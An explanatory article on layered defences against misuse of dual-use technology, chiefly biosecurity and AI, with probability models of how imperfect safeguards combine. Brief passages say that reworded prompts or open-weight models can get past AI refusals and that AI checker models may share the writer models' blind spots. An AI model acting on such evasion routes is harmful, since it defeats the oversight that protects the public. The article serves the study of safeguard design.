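# Layered security for dual-use technology: prevention, deterrence, detection and rapid response

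## The four layers and where the model comes from

Layered security for dual-use technology aims to limit the misuse of useful technologies by combining several imperfect defences, so that if an attacker gets past one, another may still stop them. Soldiers and engineers call this principle defence in depth. Specialists in biosecurity (the effort to keep disease from becoming a weapon) and AI policy now discuss a version with four layers: prevention, deterrence, detection and rapid response.

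### Dual-use technology

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Official definitions are often narrower. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Harris, Acton and Lin contrast two of them. The European Commission's definition covers goods with both civil and military uses, while a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology focused on the user, since the same techniques can serve human betterment or bioterrorism depending on who uses them. Researchers at the University of Maryland also counted accidents. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the arms-control sense of the term from a looser one, which covers any harmful use that a technology's developers did not intend. The looser sense is more useful for layered security because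 people outside any military can also do serious harm, such as a criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers.

Gene synthesis is the standard example of dual-use technology. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and researchers use it to develop drugs and vaccines. In 2002 scientists also used it to rebuild the polio virus, working from a recipe on the internet and sequences from a mail-order supplier. The International Committee of the Red Cross listed that experiment among its warnings the same year in *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*.

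Tools that find software flaws are even more purely dual-use, because a company looking for flaws to fix runs the same search as an intruder looking for flaws to exploit. For this reason, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that AI systems judge each request on several dimensions that bear on whether an answer would help attackers more than defenders, rather than simply refusing certain topics.

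General-purpose AI can assist with both of the other examples and with much else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the added danger to how such systems connect steps that used to require different people: searching the literature, generating candidate designs, planning experiments, fixing procedures that fail, choosing materials, and running automated laboratory equipment. Help with each of these steps would benefit a poisoner as well as a medicinal chemist.

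### What each layer does

Prevention makes a harmful use hard or impossible by restricting knowledge, tools or materials before an attacker has them. Suppliers run most of it. DNA companies check orders and customers, AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and laboratories lock up their pathogens, while governments write the licensing and export rules behind these checks. Some suppliers use managed access, giving a dangerous capability only to vetted users.

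Deterrence influences an attacker's decision whether to attack. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by making a severe penalty likely. It is the job of police, prosecutors and courts or, where the attacker is a state, of governments with sanctions and armed forces. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. No agency runs denial, which is a by-product of the other layers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, counts stopping an adversary from obtaining a capability as part of denial, which overlaps with prevention. One way to distinguish the two is by whether the effect depends on what the attacker knows. A locked cabinet can stop a thief who doesn't know about the lock, but it deters only thieves who do.

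Detection means noticing an attempt or an attack, before or after harm begins. The people who do it include staff who review suspicious use of an AI service, network security teams, intelligence officers, and epidemiologists who follow hospital reports and test wastewater. Detection continues for longer than any other layer, from the first suspicious message to the last new case.

Punishing an attack depends on attribution, the separate job of establishing who was responsible. Ottorino Cosivi of the World Health Organization (WHO) told the Red Cross's 2002 meeting that the WHO would investigate and help contain an outbreak in the same way whether it was natural or deliberate, but would be in no position to determine who had caused it. Harris and colleagues consider the difficulty of attribution the main reason deterrence works less well against biological and computer attacks than it has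 against nuclear ones. Few actors can build a nuclear weapon, but a great many can send malicious code, and the victim may never learn where it came from.

Rapid response means stopping, containing or repairing harm once someone knows of an attempt or a weakness. Emergency services, hospitals, vaccine makers and software maintainers carry it out. It usually follows an attack, but fixing a software flaw before any intruder exploits it also counts. Resilience is the broader capacity of a society or system to withstand harm and recover from it, and it depends on work done years in advance, such as building spare manufacturing capacity.

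### One attempt, from idea to aftermath

Suppose that a man with a grievance and some scientific training wants to start an outbreak of disease. (He is invented, and so is everything he does.)

When a would-be attacker has only an idea, deterrence is nearly the only layer that can affect him. He may fear prison, but that threat does little if he expects the outbreak to look natural and nobody to come for him. Denial can still deter him if he believes that suppliers will turn him away or that doctors will contain the disease within days. Neither form of deterrence has much effect if he does not care about being caught and has not thought much about whether the plan will work. The remaining chance of stopping him at this stage is that he tells a friend who calls the police.

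Next he asks an AI system to help him plan. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons in controlled trials when they had access to a leading AI model. A written plan is not yet a weapon, but the finding gives AI companies a reason to act at this stage. The model may refuse him, which is prevention, and the company may notice the pattern of his questions, which is detection. He can avoid both by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without a company seeing what they type.

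Acquisition exposes the attacker more, since he has to deal with other people. The Commission wants monitoring of DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories (which run experiments for remote customers), benchtop synthesis machines, and any other point where a digital design could become physical material. A DNA supplier compares his order with a database of known pathogens and toxins and may ask who he is. If the supplier rejects the order and tells nobody, it has blocked one purchase, but he can try a less careful firm. A blocked attacker's move to another tool, supplier, target or method is called displacement. If the supplier reports him as well as rejecting the order, it turns a prevention measure into a detection measure and brings in the police. Screening can also miss the order. The Commission cites work from late 2025 in which researchers used AI design tools to alter dangerous proteins so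 that most commercial screening programs failed to recognise them.

If he gets his material, he works in private, where few outsiders have a chance to notice him. Tamas Bartfai, a neuroscientist at the 2002 meeting, made this point about weapons research generally, saying that a few large, centrally controlled sites are easier to check than many small ones.

Then he attacks without announcing it, so the first sign is sick people. The response now depends on detection. Hospitals cannot isolate patients whose illness they have not recognised, and each day of delay gives the disease more time to spread.

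After an outbreak begins, two groups work side by side. Doctors and public health officials treat patients and distribute protective equipment, tests, drugs and eventually vaccines. Investigators try to establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was behind it. The success of both groups also affects whether future attackers are deterred. An arrest strengthens deterrence by punishment, and containing the outbreak quickly strengthens deterrence by denial even if the police never find the attacker, but a long outbreak with no culprit identified weakens both.

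An attack on software goes through the same stages in different proportions. The attacker may not need a supplier, so defenders have fewer chances to stop him at the acquisition stage. But they can repair the flaw itself, which protects everyone who installs the repair.

### Where the model comes from

In warfare, a commander who defends in depth places forces in successive positions, so that an enemy who breaks through the front loses time and strength before reaching anything vital. Nuclear engineers adopted the term "defense in depth" for protection against accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for multiple independent layers of protection because it assumes that people and machines will fail. Its 1980 fire rules require plants to prevent fires, to detect and put out the ones that start anyway, and to make sure that a fire that keeps burning cannot stop the reactor from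 shutting down safely. These rules cover prevention, detection and response, but not deterrence, because a fire cannot be deterred.

The deterrence layer came from Cold War strategy. Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007), in *A Web of Prevention?*, trace the phrase "web of deterrence" to debates about flexible response, the doctrine NATO adopted in 1967 in place of massive nuclear retaliation. Flexible response called for a range of forces able to meet any attack at its own level. In 1993 Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, applied the phrase to chemical and biological weapons. He argued that no arms-control regime could guarantee complete success and that governments should add other measures to it. His web had four elements: verifiable global arms control, export controls, defensive and protective measures, and determined responses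 to anyone who acquired or used such weapons.

British policy followed similar lines. The Ministry of Defence described four "inter-related pillars" in 1999, and the Foreign Office made them central to a consultation paper in April 2002. *Return to Geneva* (Pearson, 2002) explains each one. Arms control rested on three treaties, from 1925, 1972 and 1993. Preventing supply meant export controls on agents and dual-use equipment. Deterring use meant assuring an aggressor that the weapons would bring no advantage, that the response would be proportionately serious, and that individuals at every level would be held personally responsible. Defending against use covered detection, warning, physical protection and medical care. Pearson considered the pillars very similar to his own scheme, which he had by then broadened and renamed a "web of reassurance".

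The older schemes do not match the four layers exactly. The table sorts them approximately, with the 2026 Harvard framework for comparison.

| Scheme | Prevention | Deterrence | Detection | Rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of deterrence, 1993 | Arms control; export controls | Determined responses to acquisition or use | Verification of treaties | Defensive and protective measures |
| British four pillars, 1999 and 2002 | Arms control; preventing supply | Deterring use | Within "defending": identification and warning | Within "defending": protection and medical care |
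| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, 2026 | Prevention | The combined effect of all the other measures | Detection; attribution | Readiness, response and resilience |

Deterrence fits awkwardly in a column of its own because Pearson in 1993 and, more recently, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues have treated it as both the purpose of the whole web and one strand in it.

International action in the 1990s focused almost exclusively on strengthening the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention through a new protocol with declarations and inspections, according to Feakes and colleagues. By Pearson's account, about fifty of the roughly 55 countries active in the talks were ready in July 2001 to accept the draft or work from it. The United States rejected it, and many delegations saw no point in continuing without the Americans.

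The phrase "web of prevention" dates from after that failure, although sources disagree on when. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021) places the concept in the early 1990s, while Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, credits the Red Cross with introducing it in 2002. The 2021 paper's evidence for the earlier date is a 1993 article by Pearson, one of its co-authors, which has "web of deterrence" in its title. Most likely, the idea dates from 1993 and the wording from the Red Cross campaign, which opened with a public appeal in September 2002. By August 2003, an ICRC campaign leaflet, *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, placed the "web of prevention" at the core of the appeal.

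The new wording suited the Red Cross's wider audience. Pearson had written mainly about governments and their adversaries, but the Red Cross was also addressing scientists, doctors and companies, who cannot threaten anyone but can review a risky experiment or turn down an order. The ICRC's *Report on "Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity"* (2003) lists disease surveillance, criminal law, public health preparedness, codes of conduct and education among the strands, and describes each measure as necessary but none as sufficient.

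AI developers have since adopted the older military term "defence in depth". An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it as training a model to avoid harmful behaviour, adding further safeguards, and monitoring the model's use after release, and compares it to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. These layers mostly serve prevention and detection, so a company can have them all and still depend on outsiders for punishment and emergency care.

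### The dispute over weight

Almost everyone in this debate supports using more than one layer. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends filters on biological AI tools, checks before DNA synthesis, disease surveillance and better attribution as parts of one layered defence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense names eight functions that a strategy must connect. The disagreement is over which layer to rely on most, and it matters because the layers compete for money and can interfere with each other.

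Feakes and colleagues recount a 2006 exchange in which Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, warned that biological and computer expertise would soon let a single person cause widespread disruption, and urged scientists to avoid risky experiments. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, called the controls he took Rees to be proposing "foolish and wicked". He argued that if Western universities refused to train Sudanese pathologists, Khartoum would have no capable public health service the next time a virus began spreading down the Nile. He was objecting that prevention, pursued hard enough, deprives detection and response of the skills they need.

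Twenty years later the positions are more elaborate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call exclusive reliance on prevention unrealistic and put their main hope in resilience, on the theory that attackers lose interest in a society that recovers quickly. The security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California puts most emphasis on detection and attribution in its summary of a 2026 biosecurity workshop (CGSR, 2026), because it expects biological attackers to act covertly. It judges that most of the necessary technology already exists but that nobody has yet joined it into a working defence in depth. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also observe that biological agents copy themselves and spread quickly while defence is slow and reactive, which gives an argument for putting prevention first. If they are right, stopping an attack before release is far better than having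 doctors contain it afterwards, provided that suppliers and AI companies can stop it.

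## How imperfect layers combine

The combined protection of several imperfect defences depends on whether they fail independently. Two defences fail independently if an attacker who gets past one is no more likely than any other attacker to get past the next.

Suppose four defences fail independently, and 1,000 people each attempt an attack that has to get through all four in turn. The first defence lets through 10% of the attempts that reach it, the second 50%, the third 20% and the fourth 50%. A hundred attempts get past the first defence, 50 past the second, 10 past the third and 5 past the fourth. The overall success rate is the product of the four rates: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Together the defences stop 995 of the 1,000 attempts, even though two of them let through half of what reaches them.

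Now suppose ten of the thousand attackers are experts who each have a 90% chance of getting past any given defence. The other 990 are slightly less able than before, so testing each defence separately on all thousand would still give pass rates of 10%, 50%, 20% and 50%. The table shows the average number of attackers remaining at each stage over many repetitions.

| Stage | Experts left | Others left | Total | Total if independent |
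|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the first defence | 9.0 | 91.0 | 100 | 100 |
| After the second | 8.1 | 45.1 | 53.2 | 50 |
| After the third | 7.3 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 10 |
| After the fourth | 6.6 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 5 |

About 11 attacks succeed, instead of the 5 that would succeed if the defences were independent. Experts make up 1% of the attackers but account for 60% of the successes, because each defence stops mostly weak attackers and the next one faces a stronger group. Adding more defences of the same kind also helps less. A fifth defence with an average pass rate of 50% would cut the successes from 5 to 2.5 if all the defences were independent, but here it cuts them from about 11 to 8.

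Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the general form of this effect for two safeguards, following earlier work on software by Eckhardt and Lee. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how far the two rise and fall together from case to case. The covariance between the first two defences above is about 0.003, which accounts for the three extra attackers per thousand after the second stage. Ghanem also defines a coincident-failure ratio, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher one means correlated failure. The ratio can also fall below 1 if each defence is strong where the other is weak. Over all four defences in the example, it is about 2.2.

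Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance that all safeguards fail together depends on whether their failures are independent. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

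### Many attempts, many defences

Defenses that give each attempt a 0.5% chance of success are poor protection if a single success would be a catastrophe. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) works out what happens as the number of attempted attacks grows, with a focus on cyberattacks by AI. A computer worm that fails against a target once will usually fail every time, because every copy uses the same technique. AI agents that each invented their own attack would give the attacker a fresh chance with every attempt.

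Lohn first considers a blockade strategy, in which the defender hopes that at least one defence holds. Let p be the chance that any one defence fails, n the number of defences and N the number of attempts. One attempt gets through everything with probability p^n, so it fails with probability 1 − p^n, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The chance L of at least one breach is therefore

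L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a breach. A million attempts would almost certainly breach the same ten defences, but 25 such defences would bring the chance back below one in a thousand. When the risk is small, the formula simplifies to N ≈ L / p^n, where N is the number of attempts, L is the chance of a breach, p is each defence's failure rate and n is the number of defences. Each extra defence therefore lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk.

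Lohn gives every defence the same failure rate, which is cautious because unequal rates with the same average would stop more attempts. For example, two defences that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attempts, if their failures are independent. A defence that always fails combined with one that never fails has the same average failure rate of 50%, but together they stop everything.

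A defender can also accept that every defence will fall eventually, so long as someone finds the intruder first. Lohn calls this a delay strategy. The intruder needs time τ to beat each defence, and the defender finds intruders at a steady rate λ. The chance of getting past one defence unnoticed is then e^(−λτ), and the chance of getting past n of them is e^(−λτn). Over N attempts,

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

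This is the blockade formula with e^(−λτ) in place of p. If finding an intruder takes about as long on average as beating one defence, so that λτ = 1, an intruder gets past each defence unnoticed 37% of the time. With twenty such defences, the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is about 0.2%.

Relative speed matters much more in this formula than absolute speed. If AI doubled the speed of both sides, λτ would stay the same, and one extra defence would offset the additional attempts faster attackers could make. If AI doubled only the attackers' speed, λτ would halve and the defender would need twice as many defences. Lohn finds it hard to predict which will happen. Scanning a network is already automatic, and a phishing email still has to wait for a person to open it. Defenders can also slow attacks on purpose, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

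Attackers who learn are harder to stop. Lohn supposes that once an attacker has beaten a defence, it stays beaten for that attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding, so beating n defences one after another takes about n(1 − p)/p failures. Without detection this attacker always wins in the end. But each failure gives the defender a chance d of noticing, and across A attackers the chance of at least one breach is

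L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1−p)/p))^A

Lohn's example has 15 defences that take about 20 tries each, a 5% chance of detection per try, and 100,000 attackers. To succeed, an attacker must go undetected through 15 × 19 = 285 failed tries, which has a probability of about 4.5 in ten million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is a little under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the tries each one takes or the detection rate cuts that chance to the order of one in a hundred million. By the same formula, halving the detection rate to 2.5% raises the expected number of breaches to about 73.

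The 5% result also favours the defender because Lohn's formula assumes that every attacker fails exactly 285 times, the average, before succeeding. Some would need far fewer attempts, and they are the most likely to escape notice. With this variation included, an attacker gets past a single defence undetected with probability p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)), or about 51%, and gets past all 15 about 4.5 times in 100,000. With 100,000 attackers, at least one breach is then almost certain, and getting the risk back under 5% takes 22 defences rather than 15. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, because each extra defence roughly halves an attacker's chances.

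The blockade and delay formulas assume that all attempts are independent. The formula for attackers who learn assumes this only between attackers, because a defence that an attacker has beaten stays beaten for that attacker. All three formulas also treat the defences as independent, so beating one makes the next no easier. For attackers who learn, Lohn assumes that they do not share what they learn, and that a defender who catches one can see which defences broke and repair them all. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the fact that fixing a flaw after catching one attacker also stops everyone else who had found it.

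Fifteen independent defences would be hard to achieve, and 22 would be harder. Lohn mentions passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, anomaly detection, intrusion detection and restricted permissions, and warns that each can slow down work or annoy users. An organisation might own twenty such products and still have few independent defences if an attacker could switch most of them off with one stolen administrator password.

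### Which defence to improve

A defender who cannot add many defences can still improve the existing ones. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, analyse how to divide effort between them for the worst disasters imaginable. They write the probability that a given risk leads to human extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global despite the response, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leaves no lasting survivors despite humanity's resilience. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the formula holds whether or not the defences are independent. Independence matters when someone improves one defence and assumes the others will perform as before.

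Under that assumption, halving any of the three numbers halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a defender should compare relative rather than absolute improvements, and ask which number the next sum of money can halve the most times. In the example with four defences, lowering the first pass rate from 10% to 5% cuts successful attacks from 5 to 2.5, and so does lowering the last from 50% to 25%. Lowering the last rate by five percentage points, from 50% to 45%, cuts them only to 4.5.

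Some layers may not deserve money, because their failure rates are close to 100% and very hard to reduce. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so one proposal is to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and little on trying to keep the damage from becoming global.

Diminishing returns are the reason to split a budget between layers. Suppose the first million dollars spent on prevention halves its failure rate, the second cuts what remains by 40%, and the third cuts it by only 10%, while the first million spent on response cuts its failure rate by a quarter. A defender with two million dollars should put it all into prevention, which leaves 30% of the original risk, compared with 37.5% after an even split. With three million, the last million should go to response, which leaves 22.5% of the risk, compared with 27% if it also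 went to prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend defending in depth only where the total budget is fairly large. A small budget should go to whichever layer is cheapest to improve.

They acknowledge that they have left out interactions between the layers, such as travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Strong attackers are another reason why some halvings are worth more than others. Suppose better screening halves the ordinary attackers' chances of passing the first defence but doesn't affect the ten experts. Total successes then fall from about 10.9 to 8.7, a drop of a fifth rather than a half. Halving only the experts' chances would prevent 3.3 successful attacks, although it would hardly change that defence's average pass rate.

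### Delay, detection and response

Multiplying pass rates ignores time, which can make a set of defences look better than it is. A steel door without an alarm may defeat most burglars, but one with all weekend to work on it will get in. In the late 1990s Winn Schwartau, a computer security writer, proposed a rule for such cases under the name time-based security. A system is secure if

P > D + R

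where P is the time that protection holds an attacker up, D is the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender takes to react to it.

In his example, a thief with a hammer breaks a jeweller's window instantly, so P = 0. The alarm goes off within a second, and the thief expects the police to take two minutes to arrive. The exposure time, D + R, is therefore 121 seconds, and the owner has to consider how much a thief could take in that time. For an office network, he allows 10 seconds for software to detect an intruder, two minutes to alert somebody, five minutes for that person to reach a computer and two minutes to fix the problem, a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. He adds that alerting somebody can take 64 hours.

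Schwartau prefers to set P, the protection time, at zero for computer networks, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will withstand a new kind of attack. In a Times Higher Education article, he concludes that defenders should speed up detection and reaction and rely less on protection. His rule leaves room for prevention where defenders can measure delay, as bank vault makers do by timing how long a cutting torch takes to get through the metal.

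The inequality shows how prevention, detection and rapid response depend on one another, which multiplying percentages does not. Each extra hour of delay gives the police or engineers another hour to act, but only if someone has raised the alarm. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) similarly argues that even excellent guards at nuclear sites are no use if nobody detects the attackers or nothing delays them. Average response times can also mislead. If response takes one hour on a weekday and ten on a Sunday, an attacker who needs three hours will choose Sunday.

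The inequality fits disease less well, because an outbreak has no moment at which the attacker has finished. Exposure time still matters, but damage grows at an increasing rate as it lengthens. If cases double every three days, the outbreak will be four times its original size when a response takes effect after six days, and 16 times when it takes effect after 12. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection and standing response plans for harms that spread by themselves.

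### Deterrence works through the other layers

None of these formulas has a term for deterrence. It would be a mistake to add one by treating deterrence as another defence with its own pass rate, because deterrence affects how many people attack, and much of its effect comes from the chance of success that the other layers leave them. In a simple model, an attacker goes ahead if

chance of success × payoff > cost + expected penalty

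Suppose an attacker values success at 100, would spend 4 on an attempt and faces an expected penalty of 5 (the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity). At a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 10, more than the combined 9 of spending and expected penalty, so the attacker goes ahead. If better screening by suppliers lowers the chance to 8%, the attempt is worth 8 and the attacker gives up. Had the attacker kept trying, the better screening would have prevented only a fifth of the successes, but by deterring the attempts it prevents all of them. Raising the expected penalty from 5 to 7, perhaps through better attribution, would also have deterred the attacker.

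Suppose an official estimates that fear of failure deters half of all attackers, counts this as a separate defence with a 50% pass rate, and then cuts spending on screening. Attackers become more likely to succeed, so fear of failure deters fewer of them. The official has counted the same protection twice, because the deterrence depended on the screening.

Deterrence by denial also depends on the attacker being near the point of indifference. Reducing the chance of success from 60% to 48%, or from 3% to 2%, does not change this attacker's decision. In the earlier example with ten experts, an ordinary attacker has about a 0.4% chance of getting past all four defences, and an expert has about 66%. If they all face the payoff, cost and penalty above and know their own odds, the ten experts attack and the 990 ordinary attackers do not. Successes fall from about 11 to between 6 and 7. That is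 a real gain, but it comes from deterring people who would nearly always have failed. An ordinary attacker who valued success at 10,000 instead of 100 would attack despite those odds.

### Do defences really fail independently?

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a software engineering technique in which several programmers write the same program separately and a vote among the finished programs decides the output. The vote removes nearly all errors if the programs fail independently, because most of them will rarely be wrong about the same input.

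Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against a program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time.

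The 27 versions failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. At least two versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 predicted from their individual failure rates. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so shared teaching did not explain the shared mistakes. The researchers offered several possible explanations, including that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes. They traced the two shared faults they described to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and of geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in close cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot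 that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the tool or programming language did not eliminate these shared failures. For example, many programs drew the wrong circle around three points.

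Voting still cut the average failure rate by about two thirds, from 387 failures in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But at least one group in twenty failed exactly 419 times, which suggests that voting removed the errors unique to one program and left those that several programs shared. How different programs look is therefore a poor guide to whether they fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) criticises existing research on AI-written programs for measuring correctness and variety, since neither shows whether the programs fail together.

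Security is probably a harder case than either experiment, because the test inputs were random, whereas an attacker looks for the input on which everything fails. Bunn similarly distinguishes safety engineering, which protects against accidents and human error, from security, which has to deal with people who may think of something the designers did not.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly separate systems. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The plane had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, each with its own pumps, power sources and fluid, and the aviation industry had considered the loss of all three impossible. Shrapnel from the engine cut all three. The shared cause can also come from far outside the system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision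 between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway that others were using for take-off.

AI safeguards may share a built-in cause of failure. Ghanem considers software that one AI model writes, another checks and a third attacks to find its weaknesses. Two companies can have separate management, money and staff, and so meet the usual standards for independent checking, while both rely on models descended from the same original or trained on much the same data. The checking model may then miss the flaws that the writing model tends to produce. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it across all three roles. Dung and Mai checked seven methods of keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven general ways such methods could fail. They tentatively found that many of the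 methods shared weaknesses, though the overlap varied a good deal.

Dung and Mai conclude that a mediocre safeguard with unusual weaknesses can add more protection than a good one that shares the weaknesses of existing safeguards. If an existing filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, a second filter that misses the same 10% adds nothing, but a check that misses 40% of requests independently of the first reduces the share that gets past both to 4%. Ghanem expects differently built models, rule-based analysis tools and mathematical proofs to restore some independence, each for the kinds of flaw it covers. By the same reasoning, an AI company's refusals and a DNA supplier's customer checks should overlap less than two AI filters built on one model. A cleverly worded prompt might get past the AI company's refusals, but it wouldn't give the user a university address to show the supplier. A scientist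 with a real laboratory job might still get past both.

### When extra guards reduce security

An extra layer of defence may make a system less secure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could leave the plants less secure, for three reasons: a new component can cause the whole system to fail, people may do less when they believe others will do the job, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

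Sagan illustrates the first danger with aircraft engines. Adding an engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, adding guards makes it more likely that one of them is an insider working for the attackers. If each recruit has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five includes at least one about 5% of the time, and a force of 20 about 18% of the time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

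Bunn replied that the answer depends on numbers nobody had measured. One traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but may hardly matter in a force of 20. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, so that nobody is alone with a critical task. Bunn also questioned how Sagan modelled slackening, or "social shirking". In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead reduced each guard's effectiveness by a proportion. The table gives the calculated chance that at least one guard does the job under these assumptions.

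| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With subtraction, two guards give the most protection and six give none. With a 15% cut, protection peaks at about five guards and then declines slowly, and with a 5% cut it keeps rising towards 100%. Bunn finds the first pattern implausible because large forces guard many sites around the world, and the people in charge do not seem to consider those forces worthless. Adding guards could also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay and fight in a bigger force. But Bunn also cites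 interviews suggesting that the rush to strengthen security after 2001 made some guards work longer hours and lowered hiring standards, which would support Sagan's argument.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system that hires more guards whenever it seems unsafe. When the capacity to vet and supervise guards stayed fixed, security improved at first, then fell as more insiders got in. The system responded by hiring more guards, which lowered security further. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the insider problem. Overconfidence alone did not cause a reversal, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it cannot establish how often that reasoning applies to real guards. Because the reversal came from hiring faster than guards could be vetted, the result suggests keeping hiring within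 vetting capacity.

Sagan's argument about guards can also apply to organisations. A DNA company might check orders less carefully because it believes AI companies already turn dangerous people away, while AI companies relax their own checks because they expect DNA suppliers to catch whatever gets through. Adding a second check would then make the first one worse, and the combined protection could be lower than an estimate made by multiplying their separate test results.

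Bunn proposed collecting data to settle the dispute over guards. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag, and officials could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. The results would apply only to attackers like those in the exercise, since a force that reliably beats three intruders may lose to ten. Mock attacks are also useful for testing layered security in general, because they can put the same attackers through every defence in turn. In the example with ten experts, separate tests of the four defences would predict five successful attacks per thousand, while a test that followed the same mixed group of attackers through all four would show eleven.

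## The case for prevention first

Prevention comes first because some harms can't be undone. A bank can refund fraud victims, but a contagious disease can't be recalled once it has reached several cities. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that biological weapons concern him most because they are so destructive and so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, doctors and investigators who respond afterwards can only limit the damage.

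Threats of punishment come before an attack, but they may not deter the people most likely to attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue this about AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They rely on deterrence between powerful states, but they consider terrorist groups and small pariah states ("rogue actors") too unpredictable to deter, so they would limit these actors' capabilities instead.

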